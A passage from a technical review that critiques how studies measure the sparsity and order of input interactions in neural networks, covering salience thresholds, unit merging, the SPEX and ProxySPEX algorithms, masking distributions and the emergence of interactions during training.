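| Chen and colleagues | selecting salient terms | above 5% of the largest effect |
| Chen and colleagues | comparing lists | the 100 or 50 largest effects |
| Zhang and colleagues | counting | above 2% of the average output change |
| Zhang and colleagues | testing the fit | the 100 largest effects |
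| Qin and colleagues | comparing prompts | above 0.1 after rescaling the largest effect to 1 |
| Qin and colleagues | testing the fit | the largest 3% or 5% of effects |

Keeping only the top 100 terms sets the length of the list in advance. Keeping a fixed percentage of terms does too, but the length then doubles with every added input unit. Three per cent of all AND and OR terms is 61 terms for ten units and about 63,000 for 20.

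When the threshold is tied to the largest effect, a change in that effect alone can change the count. Suppose an input has one effect of 1 and forty effects of 0.1. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is 0.05 and all 41 effects are salient. If the largest effect grows to 3, the threshold rises to 0.15 and only that effect remains salient, although the other forty still add up to 4.

The 2% rule avoids this problem, but it sets the same threshold for every input to a model, because Zhang and colleagues average the output change over all inputs. If masking changes the output for one input by only a fifth of the average, an effect must exceed 10% of that input's own change to count. Inputs that the network responds to weakly will therefore tend to look sparse. An effect just above the threshold is also no larger than the error their search permits on a masked output.

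These differences make published counts hard to compare. For example, the tabular network's average count was 54 at a 10% threshold and would be the same or higher at 5%. Counts also vary widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation 52. Since counts can't be negative, at least one passage must have had a count above 80.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* cites the 2024 theorem as proof that 50 to 150 interactions are enough for an input. The theorem contains no such range, and the averages reported with it for language models run from 29 to 51 and count only AND terms.

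### Two invented curves

The effect of the threshold depends on how quickly the effects shrink from the largest to the smallest. Suppose one network has 1,023 effects and the k-th largest has size e^(−k/20). In another network, the k-th largest has size 1/k. The table shows about how many effects reach each threshold, and what share of the total absolute effect they hold:

| Threshold | e^(−k/20): terms | Share of total | 1/k: terms | Share of total |
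|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 90% | 10 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 95% | 20 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 99% | 100 | 69% |

At a threshold of 0.05, the second network looks three times as sparse as the first, but its 20 salient terms account for less than half of the total effect. At a threshold of 0.001, the second network has 1,000 salient terms and the first has 138.

Ren and colleagues describe the effects below their threshold as falling roughly exponentially, which is closer to the first curve. If that holds in general, moving the threshold between 5% and 10% would change a count by perhaps a quarter, and lowering it to 1% would add about half. The counts would be inexact but still far below the number of possible terms.

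Plotting R² against the number of terms would be better than counting the terms above a threshold. If the two curves gave the sizes of Fourier coefficients, the squared coefficients would determine R² directly. The first network would need 30 terms to reach an R² of 0.95, and the second only 12. To reach 0.995, the first would need 53 and the second 109. Which network is sparser therefore depends on the R² required, and a single count cannot show this. AND and OR terms overlap, so researchers would have to compute their R² from the masked outputs for each number of terms. The R² of 0.997 for 100 terms in the 2026 study is one point on such a plot.

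Chen and colleagues plot a measure of fit against the number of terms, but it uses only the fully visible and fully masked outputs, so it can't show how well a list predicts the outputs for partially masked inputs. Their formula, as printed, also sums absolute effects. If the total absolute effect were ten times the change in output, even the complete list would score 10/19, or 0.53, instead of 1.

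Qin and colleagues tried 16 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20. At each one, they ranked language models by how much each model's interactions changed when they slightly reworded a prompt. The rankings were almost identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that their comparisons between models don't depend on the threshold. The counts could still vary with the threshold, because they could double for every model without changing the ranking.

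### Merging small units into larger ones

Suppose researchers treat two words, a and b, as one phrase and always show or hide them together. By the matching identity, the phrase has the effect

I(a) + I(b) + I(ab).

For "never" and "fails" in the earlier example, this is −1 − 2 + 5 = 2. The double negative is now an effect of order one, and the list no longer shows that each word alone lowers the score.

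The same happens in larger sets. The interaction between the phrase and another word c is I(ac) + I(bc) + I(abc), so a three-word interaction becomes part of a pairwise one. Each original AND term goes into exactly one merged term, and its order stays the same or falls. Merging therefore can't raise the highest order or increase the number of nonzero terms. It can increase the number of salient terms, since three effects of 0.04 are each below a threshold of 0.05 but may combine into one of 0.12. If the whole input is merged into one unit, a single first-order term fits perfectly.

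A Fourier list can lose even more when words are merged. If two words are always visible or hidden together, the number of visible words in the pair is always even, so the pair's Fourier term never changes sign and becomes part of the constant. In the example, the pair term accounted for 71% of the variance over the four masked states before merging. After merging, the list contains only a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1 for the phrase.

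Some merging is sensible because the pieces a model receives are not always meaningful. Qin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one token. If tokens were the units, an interaction between the two pieces could appear for the first model but not the second, even if both treat the word the same way. Qin and colleagues therefore use whole words as units. The order of an interaction is then the number of words involved, which does not show how many tokens the model had to combine.

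### Leaving the other units visible

Most of these studies also mask only some of the input. Let R be the set of units that always stay visible. The measured AND effect of a set S of selected units is then

J(S) = Σ_{T⊆R} I(S∪T),

where I is the effect researchers would find if they could mask every unit.

This follows from writing each measured output v(L∪R) as v(∅) plus all the effects inside L∪R. The AND formula adds and subtracts these outputs over all subsets L of S. An effect that is missing at least one unit of S is added as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels. The remaining effects contain all of S and some, all or none of the visible units. Ren and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix, as a step toward a result about Shapley values.

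Suppose researchers mask only "fails" and always leave "never" visible. The measured effect of "fails" is then −2 + 5 = 3, because it includes the interaction between the two words. "Fails" therefore appears to raise the score, although it lowers the score on its own. The value of 3 is correct for a sentence that contains "never".

As with merging, each original term goes into exactly one measured term of the same or lower order, or into the constant. Leaving units visible can therefore hide high-order interactions but can't create them.

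Unlike the AND formula, the OR formula starts from the complete input and masks only the units in S, so its result is the same whether or not researchers mask the others. If the whole output is written in OR terms, leaving a unit visible throughout means that the OR effects involving it aren't measured, but they aren't added to smaller sets either. The published lists mix AND and OR terms, so the folding of effects into smaller sets affects their AND part.

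### What the published units conceal

For images, Zhang and colleagues mask only the ten most active of the 25 blocks. Each measured AND effect therefore combines 2^15, or 32,768, effects among all the blocks, and an interaction of order 17 can appear as a pair. If an interaction involved five blocks chosen at random, there would be a 70% chance that at most two of them were among the ten, in which case it would appear as order one or two or be absorbed into the constant term. The most active blocks are not a random choice, so the true chance may be lower. Each block also covers many positions in the layer (10 by 10 in the ResNets and 22 by 22 in VGG-16), and any combination of features inside one block counts as order one.

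Zhang and colleagues check their monotonicity and smoothness criteria on the 13 merged blocks, which leave no part of the photograph permanently visible, and not on the units used for the counts. The criteria and the counts therefore concern two different functions of the same photograph, and the function defined on the merged blocks can meet the criteria even if the one used for the counts does not.

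For text, Ren and colleagues leave at least 20 words visible, so each measured effect combines more than a million others. They never mask the stop words listed in NLTK, a language-processing library. Its English list includes "no" and "not", which can reverse a phrase's meaning. Because "not" is always visible, its interaction with "good" becomes part of the effect of "good".

Qin and colleagues mask every word in a multiple-choice question and its answer options, leaving only the prompt template visible. One interaction they report joins "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs". Its effect fell from 0.52 to −0.06 when they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template. If they had left "NOT" visible, they would have counted it as an interaction among the other three words.

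The definition of "low order" also varies. Qin and colleagues call an interaction low-order if it involves at most a third of the words, so an interaction among four of 13 words qualifies. Under the pruning paper's limit of three words, the same interaction would be high-order.

The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* each use 100 sentences on the same list of topics, but they select different input units. The 2026 study uses meaningful words and phrases chosen by hand, while the pruning paper samples ten content words at random. Treating a phrase as one unit hides interactions between the words inside it. Sampling single words can expose some of these interactions, but when only one word of a phrase is selected, the interaction is counted as part of that word's effect.

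For three-dimensional objects, masking can cover the whole input, so the main issue is the merging of points into larger units. Each motorbike in the data set has 2,500 points, which researchers group into nine parts. They split the data set's wheel label into two wheels and its frame label into three sections. A network might need hundreds of points to recognise the front wheel, but this would still count as an order-one effect. Under the original labels, an interaction between the front and back wheels would also count as order one.

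Merging inputs and fixing the context keep the number of masked states manageable, but both lower the reported interaction orders. A finding that ten selected phrases in a sentence interact mainly in pairs is evidence about those phrases in that sentence, but much weaker evidence that the network combines only a few words or pixels at a time.

### Checks on the choice of units

Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that interactions among selected units describe how the network uses those units but do not explain its behaviour across the whole input. To test the method without a fixed context, they took 15-token film-review sentences and masked every combination of tokens. This produces 32,768 BERT-base outputs per sentence, with 65,536 possible AND and OR terms.

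They plot these outputs next to the predictions from the salient interactions and report a close match. This shows that the good fit does not require leaving most of a sentence visible. But they give neither R² nor the number of terms, so the result is little evidence of sparsity. Even 5% of the possible terms would be about 3,300 terms. The Berkeley group's exhaustive experiments on film reviews, which also had no fixed context, used a similar number.

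Ren and colleagues varied the size of the input units on the same images. They trained networks to recognise the handwritten digit 3 and masked squares at labelled points of the image, first 3 × 3 pixels, then 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. When ranked by size, the effects fell quickly in all three cases, and they conclude that the choice of units does not affect sparsity.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because enlarging the squares puts more pixels in each unit and also leaves fewer pixels visible throughout. Digits in this data set measure 28 × 28 pixels, so ten of the smallest squares cover at most 90 of 784 pixels. The experiment does not test dividing the same area into more units. The curves it compares are also scaled to the largest effect, so they don't show the order of the effects or how well a short list fits.

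In some experiments on open-ended questions, Qin and colleagues also selected informative words and merged related words into phrases. They reached the same conclusions about which models are sensitive to prompts, but this again tests comparisons between models, not the number or order of interactions.

Researchers could test the effect of input units directly with existing techniques. Running all 262,144 masked states of an 18-word review gives them the outputs for every way of grouping its words into phrases. Nine two-word phrases use 512 of these outputs, and ten selected words with the other eight visible use 1,024. They could therefore plot R² against the number and order of terms for single words, phrases and selected words in the same review, without running the network again.

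## Measurements on language models with hundreds of input units

A 40-word review has about a trillion masked states, too many to run. For inputs this long or longer, researchers run a sample of masked states and try to infer which terms matter. They also can't fit every candidate term, because 1,000 words contain about 8 trillion sets of five. The Berkeley group's two algorithms, SPEX and ProxySPEX, find Fourier terms without listing the candidates, and most of the interaction measurements on long prompts come from them.

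### How SPEX finds terms without trying every set

Kang and colleagues adapt a method from telecommunications, where engineers use it to recover a message from a noisy signal. It has four steps:

1. SPEX gives each input unit a random eight-bit label and builds 256 masks, one for each eight-bit pattern. A unit is visible if its label and the pattern have an odd number of 1s in common.
2. It runs the network on these masks and applies a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 sums, or bins. Each bin adds up the coefficients of many terms, and the labels of a term's units determine its bin.
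3. It repeats the 256 masks with a chosen set of units flipped, so that visible units become masked and masked units become visible. A flip reverses a term's sign if it changes an odd number of the term's units. The pattern of signs over many flips therefore identifies the term that dominates a bin.
4. It estimates that term's coefficient and subtracts it from every bin that contains it, which may leave another term dominant in one of those bins. It continues until it finds no new terms.

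In the earlier example, flipping "never" reverses the sign of the pair term for "never" and "fails", while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. SPEX uses three independent sets of labels, each with 256 bins, for a total of 768. Two large terms that collide in one set will probably fall into different bins in the other two. The method relies on sparsity here because, if many terms were large, few bins would have a single dominant term.

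The flips follow a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. An input of 1,000 words needs 55 flips. Telling apart 8 trillion sets takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers, so 55 signs leave some room for errors. A sign is wrong when the smaller coefficients in a bin outweigh the dominant one. The basic decoder always identifies a term if its degree plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the large terms they saw had a degree below five.

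Each set of labels therefore requires 256 masks in 56 versions, the original and 55 flipped ones. In total, a 1,000-word input requires 43,008 queries to the network. The number grows slowly with length, and a 200-word input requires 31,488.

### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering data sets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The input units were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, scored the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions.

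The table compares SPEX with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model and so has no interactions, and with a model of all single units and pairs, where that was feasible. It shows average R² on random masks and the number of terms SPEX recovered, for most of the length groups:

| Data set | Units | LIME | Pairwise model | SPEX | SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
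| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 209 |
| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 | 59 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | – | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 96 |
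| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

SPEX fits the shortest reviews perfectly, but this is not evidence of sparsity. It makes at least 16,128 queries, while an input of up to 13 words can be masked in at most 8,192 ways. The lists of terms it produces for these reviews also contain, on average, 37% of all possible terms.

For reviews of 32 to 63 words, single words alone explain about two thirds of the variance, and adding pairs raises this to 90%. This is good evidence of low-order interactions, and it doesn't depend on SPEX's decoder, because the pairwise model is an ordinary regression on random masks. But each length group contains only 20 reviews, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

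For the longest reviews, 82 terms explain 71% of the variance, whereas a linear model that can use every word explains 59%. Fewer than one term for every 12 words therefore explains most of the variance. Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^−100 percent of the possible coefficients are nonzero, but this figure adds no evidence of sparsity, because any method that returns a hundred terms for an input of several hundred words would give a similar one, whatever the network computes.

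### Few terms or few recoverable terms

As reviews get longer, the number of recovered terms falls from 370 to 82, but R² falls too. For the longest reviews, the recovered terms leave 29% of the variance unexplained. The drop in the number of terms therefore doesn't show that the network treats long reviews more simply, because if long reviews needed fewer terms, the smaller sets would fit just as well.

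The design of the decoder could produce this decline without any change in sparsity. Each set of labels has 256 bins whatever the length of the input. An eight-word review has 256 possible terms, so each could have its own bin, whereas in a 1,000-word review each bin contains about 2^992 terms. For terms of similar size in random bins, successive subtraction normally stalls above about 0.82 terms per bin, or about 630 terms in all. If each of 1,000 words had a small separate effect, each bin would contain about four of these effects and SPEX would recover hardly any of them, although linear regression would fit the same function easily.

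The decoder is also limited to terms of degree five or lower, even when every sign is correct. It can recover a degree-five term only if no signs are wrong, but it can recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, so it is more likely to find low-degree terms. The low degree of the terms SPEX lists is therefore partly a result of the decoder's design, and the missing variance could come from many small terms, a few high-degree terms or both.

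Two comparisons show that SPEX misses terms it could in principle have found. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on all terms up to order three reaches an R² of 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX, so SPEX must be missing some of the variance at order three or below. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on the same classifier with reviews of 256 to 512 words and kept adding masks until R² exceeded 0.9. The original experiments reached only 0.76 at about this length, so much of that shortfall came from incomplete recovery rather than a lack of structure in the network's outputs.

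### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of terms

In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues replace the coded masks with random ones. They train gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the network's output from which units are visible. They then read the Fourier terms off the trees, usually keep only the largest terms, and sometimes refit their coefficients to the network's outputs.

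The algorithm computes the terms exactly from the tree. At each split, it takes the Fourier coefficients of the masked branch and the visible branch. For each set of units, half the sum of the two coefficients becomes the coefficient of that set, and half the difference (masked minus visible) becomes the coefficient of that set plus the unit at the split. Suppose a tree splits on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" masked, the outputs are 0 and −2, which give a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "fails". With "never" visible, the outputs are −1 and 2, which give 0.5 and −1.5. Combining the branches gives −0.25 for the constant, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair, the same values as before.

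A single tree of depth d can't contain a term above degree d. Butler and colleagues tried trees with a depth limit of three, a limit of five and no limit, so ProxySPEX, unlike SPEX, does not always cap the degree at five. They tested it on the same three kinds of text. They also tested it on captioned photographs with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. For question answering, they list Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but the 3-billion-parameter model in the appendix.

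ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same R². Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was only about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. On the reviews and captioned photographs, the roughly 200 largest terms predicted the network's outputs about as well as the complete list from the trees. A 400-word review has 400 possible single-word terms and 79,800 possible pairs. Because this comparison is with the trees, if the trees explain 80% of the variance, the 200 terms explain about 80% too.

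#### How strong is the evidence for hierarchy?

Butler and colleagues attribute the saving to hierarchy, meaning that large high-degree terms usually come with large terms on subsets of the same units. Such functions resemble the staircase functions that networks learn easily, and trees learn them efficiently because they add one unit at a time. To measure hierarchy, the researchers took the k largest terms for an input, removed one unit at a time from each, and checked whether the term on the remaining units was also among the k largest. On average, more than 80% of these lower-degree terms were, for both reviews and captioned photographs.

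This rate is easier to reach than it seems, because a single-word term passes whenever the constant is on the list. Suppose a list has a constant, 60 single words and 39 pairs, and only one word of each pair is among the 60. The rate is then 80.5%. A stricter measure requires every subset of a term to be on the list. This measure falls somewhat as the lists get longer, though Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support for hierarchy. Reporting the rate separately for pairs, triples and larger sets would make the finding easier to judge.

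Some of the hierarchy also comes from the choice of basis. A three-word AND spreads equally over eight Fourier terms, so it forms a complete hierarchy even if none of the words has any effect without the other two. Twenty-five such ANDs with no words in common would need 176 Fourier terms, close to the number ProxySPEX keeps. The hierarchy finding therefore fits both a network that builds large interactions out of smaller ones and one that responds only to complete three-word combinations.

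The trees can also fit a very sparse function poorly. Butler and colleagues showed this in a simulation, using a function built from ten random terms of degree five and none of their subsets. If a language model had terms like these, ProxySPEX would probably miss them, and they would count as unexplained variance.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that using trees as a stand-in for the network introduces another kind of error, because the terms describe the trees and differ from the network's own terms wherever the trees fit badly. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes interactions from the trees faster and can correct them using the remaining differences between the trees' outputs and the network's. For interactions up to order k among n units, the correction needs far more than n^(k−1) masks. For a 400-word prompt,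 that means far more than 400 masks for pairs and 160,000 for triples, so the correction is rarely practical for long prompts.

Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. They measured errors in Shapley interactions, which combine the effects of many sets of inputs, and did not measure the number or degree of the interaction terms. For inputs too large to check exhaustively, they compared estimates with exact values only for tree models, graph networks and artificial functions, not language models. Their work therefore adds little evidence that interactions in language models are sparse on long inputs.

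### What uniform masks leave out

All the R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from uniform masks, which hide about half the units. For a 400-word prompt, the number of visible words has a standard deviation of 10, so the full prompt, which is what people actually give the model, is 20 standard deviations from the typical mask. In practice, none of 10,000 random masks would come close to the full prompt.

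Such masks make high-order AND effects almost invisible. An AND over k words is active with probability q^k if each word is visible with probability q, so an AND effect of size 1 has a variance of q^k(1 − q^k):

| Words in the AND | Half visible | 70% visible | 90% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.23 |

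With half the words visible, a ten-word AND has 0.4% of the variance of a single-word effect of the same size. With 90% visible, it has two and a half times the variance of the single-word effect. The same function can therefore look low-order or high-order depending on the mask distribution.

Suppose a network's output has a standard deviation of 1 under uniform masks, and the network adds 5 whenever ten particular words are all visible, as it might for an instruction that only works when complete. This effect accounts for about 2.4% of the variance, so a list of interactions that omits it can still have an R² of nearly 0.98 while being wrong by 5 standard deviations on the full prompt.

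The problem is smaller when the units are sentences and only a few matter. HotpotQA questions need at most three sentences, and all three are visible in an eighth of uniform masks. The DROP results are more doubtful, because the units are words and an answer may depend on many of them. When half the words in a paragraph are missing, the model often can't do the required counting or arithmetic. R² may then mainly reflect cruder effects, such as whether a number in the answer is still visible.

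#### Other mask distributions

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fitted pairwise models to CLIP and SigLIP-2, two networks that compare images with text. They varied the mask distribution by keeping each word or image patch with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. They argue that heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous.

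The list fitted with 70% of units visible worked better when the researchers deleted up to half the input, and the list fitted with 30% visible worked better when they deleted more than half. If the networks' outputs contained only single-unit and pairwise effects, all three distributions would give the same coefficients, apart from sampling error. The difference between the lists suggests that interactions among three or more units also affect the outputs, even though pairwise models fit them fairly well.

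Thies and colleagues instead make every number of visible units equally likely. With 400 words, about 5% of their masks hide fewer than 20 words, while uniform masks almost never do. They report that other sampling schemes gave similar accuracy in their benchmarks. This shows that their estimates of Shapley interactions are robust to the choice of sampling scheme. But those interactions use fixed weights for each mask size, so R² could still differ between lightly and heavily masked prompts.

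For a 400-word review, checking an existing SPEX or ProxySPEX list on lightly masked prompts would take at most 4,000 queries, with up to 1,000 masks for each of four settings (1, 5, 20 and 100 words hidden). SPEX uses far more queries to find the list.

### Tests on nearly complete prompts

Some of the Berkeley experiments use prompts that are mostly intact. In one, the researchers used each method's list to choose a fixed number of units whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the change. On long inputs, removing the units SPEX chose had larger effects than removing those chosen by linear methods. Butler and colleagues report that removing the units ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those a linear model chose. The lists are therefore informative when most of the prompt is intact. But the test measures how well a list identifies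 influential units, and a list could do this well while predicting the size of the change badly.

HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so interactions can also be compared with human judgement. The strongest interactions SPEX found overlapped with these sentences more than those found by competing methods. In one prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction joined exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds a "persistent semantic gap" in this evidence, because the annotations are a flat set while SPEX returns combinations. The overlap score has the same weakness because it measures the share of each interaction's sentences that annotators marked, so a single marked sentence would get full credit without any interaction.

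In the most direct test, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. They found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both instances of "trolley", and suggested that the model may be overfitted to the original problem.

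The group later replaced these words with synonyms, which keeps the prompt complete and avoids unusual tokens. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing only "trolley" made little difference, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. So the list obtained from masked prompts included words that also mattered in ordinary text. However, this was only one prompt of about 50 words, and replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone might have been enough. Testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms would show whether the effect needs all four words.

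### Linear surrogates and larger models

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) get useful results on long prompts without any interaction terms. In *ContextCite*, they fit a sparse linear model to find which sentences of a prompt led a language model to write a particular statement. They delete sentences instead of replacing them with a token, so the remaining text looks more natural, but they too use uniform masks. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible, whose effects were nearly additive.

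Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B, which is much larger than the open models in the SPEX experiments. On news summaries and HotpotQA, the linear model again identified influential sentences better than the alternatives. This extends the evidence that a few sentences dominate, but it doesn't show that interactions are weak. They assess predictions by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the outputs. If the output is a nonlinear but always increasing function of a sum, a linear model can rank every masked state correctly even though the output contains interactions of every order.

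The output scale may explain part of the contrast with SPEX, where linear models reached an R² of only 0.38 to 0.53 on HotpotQA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the log odds of the statement, while the Berkeley group uses a score based on its log probability, which levels off as the probability approaches 1. For example, if the log odds are −3 with two relevant sentences hidden, and revealing either one adds 3, the sentences don't interact on the log-odds scale, but their interaction accounts for 14% of the variance on the log-probability scale.

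The linear model predicted Llama-3-8B's outputs on DROP less well when the units were words than when they were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, which would mean less sparsity, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which would mean more interaction. Using sentences as units hides both effects, as merging smaller units into larger ones generally does.

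*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of linear model to individual tokens. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) extends linear explanations to text from closed models, but it measures how masking the prompt affects a smaller open model that scores the same text. Its results therefore don't measure sparsity in the closed model.

Zhang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning study used AND and OR terms, suggest SPEX and ProxySPEX as a practical way to handle longer inputs. So far, the R² measurements from these two algorithms cover only DistilBERT, CLIP and Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, all small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o mini appears only in the trolley case, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images, only in a case study of one photograph of a dog with a basketball.

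## How interactions change during training and which ones generalise

Most measurements so far come from networks that have finished training. Zhang's group extracted interactions from checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, and reports that low-order interactions dominate early. Higher orders grow later, as the network starts to overfit, meaning that it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. If overfitting were the main cause of high-order interactions, this would help explain why well-trained networks have few of them. The group has documented the timing well, but the link to overfitting is much less certain.

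### Two phases of training

Ren and colleagues found that the medium- and high-order interactions present before training faded first, leaving mainly low-order ones. The networks then gained interactions of steadily higher order. This second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen (loss is the error that training reduces).

The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases in a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. After 8 passes through the data, most of the interaction strength was at orders one and two. Medium- and high-order interactions grew stronger again later in the 256-pass run.

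The first phase may not require the network to unlearn anything. Ren and colleagues call an effect salient if it exceeds 3% of the average difference between the outputs for fully visible and fully masked inputs. Untrained networks often barely respond to their inputs, so this threshold starts very low. If the average difference grows from 0.1 before training to 5 a little later, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.15, and an unchanged effect of 0.01 stops counting as salient. The later return of high-order effects is harder to explain this way, because a rising threshold would make new effects less likely to count as salient.

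### A model of the second phase

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a regression model. They take the final network's interactions as the target and ask which effects would fit its outputs best if the switch that turns each interaction on were noisy. They set the variance of this noise to 2^k σ² for an interaction of order k, which is the rate at which the AND formula amplifies independent errors. The best effects w_T then minimise

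average over S of [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S} w_T]² + σ² Σ_T 2^{|T|} w_T²,

where v(S) is the final network's output. The second part is a penalty that doubles with every unit added to an interaction. A falling σ² represents the progress of training.

If the list contains a single interaction of order k, the solution keeps 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of its final effect. This share falls as k grows, so the model learns low orders first. With σ² = 0.01, the share is 96% for order 1, 61% for order 3 and 9% for order 5. Lowering σ² to 0.0001 raises the share for order 5 to 91%.

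The model's curves closely match the measured distributions, but the model starts from the final network's interactions, and the researchers choose σ² at each checkpoint to give the best match. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the model can't predict when the high orders will return. The result also depends on the assumption that the noise is proportional to the size of each effect. Adding noise of a fixed size to every effect would only add a constant to the error, so the best list would be the final one at every noise level. The staircase results give a separate explanation for the same sequence, based on how gradient descent finds the relevant inputs.

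### Transformers learning text

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar sequence without extracting AND or OR terms or setting a salience threshold. The paper studied interactions in the data, classified by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) jointly affect the probability of a text.

The researchers first made artificial versions of a data set, called clones, that cap how many tokens can interact. Each clone comes from a simplified transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the input and which squares the values passed between layers. With L layers, it can represent interactions among at most 2^(L−1) + 1 tokens, so two, four and six layers give caps of 3, 9 and 33. To make the clones, the researchers took 620 test examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and repeatedly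 resampled their words from each model. The clone with a cap of three includes the passage "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

They then trained an ordinary BERT-style transformer on the real stories and tested its checkpoints on the clones. On the three-token clone, the loss hardly improved after 10,000 training steps. On the nine-token clone, it levelled off after about 30,000. On the 33-token clone, and on a clone sampled from an uncapped BERT model, the loss was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-style model also learned the low-order clones first, within about 500 steps.

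This is good independent evidence that transformers learn low-order structure first, although Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may leave some unwanted correlations in the clones. But it doesn't support the idea that what networks learn later is overfitting, because the clones started from test stories and the late improvement was on these unseen texts. The simplified transformers also predicted real test stories better as their cap rose, though the deeper ones had more parameters too.

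Rende and colleagues trained a simplified three-layer transformer on sequences they generated from a rule with four-way interactions. Its test loss plateaued at the lowest level possible with two-way interactions, then at the lowest level possible with three-way ones, before falling to the level of the true rule. The model learned the highest-order interactions last, and these generalised best.

### The split-half test

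Zhang and colleagues tested generalisation more directly by dividing the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two halves and training a separate VGG-16 on each. They call an interaction in the first network generalisable if, for the same image, it is also salient in the second network and has the same sign. The networks share no training images, so an interaction found in both is unlikely to come from memorising individual images.

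More than 70% of the first-order effect passed this test, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect passed.

The fall from 70% to 33% is hard to interpret because agreement by chance also depends on order. For example, if all ten single-unit effects were salient in both networks but had random signs, half would match by chance. If only one in ten sixth-order effects were salient in each network, again with random signs, 5% of one network's salient effects would match the other's by chance. With these invented figures, the measured agreement would be 20 percentage points above chance at order one and 28 points above it at order six.

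Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights might also disagree on high-order effects, since these effects magnify small differences in outputs. If such a pair also agreed on only a third of the sixth-order effect, the disagreement in the split-half test would be little evidence of how well the effect generalises to new data. None of the studies discussed here reports this control.

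In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that generalisable interactions weaken steadily as their order increases, while those that do not generalise are strongest at medium orders. In networks trained into overfitting, the changes in interaction strength peaked at medium orders. The researchers found a similar peak when they added non-generalisable features to well-trained networks.

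However, the peak in untrained networks already resembled the peak that random outputs would produce. A medium-order peak is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has memorised its training examples or its outputs have shifted a little at random.

### Fine-tuning language models

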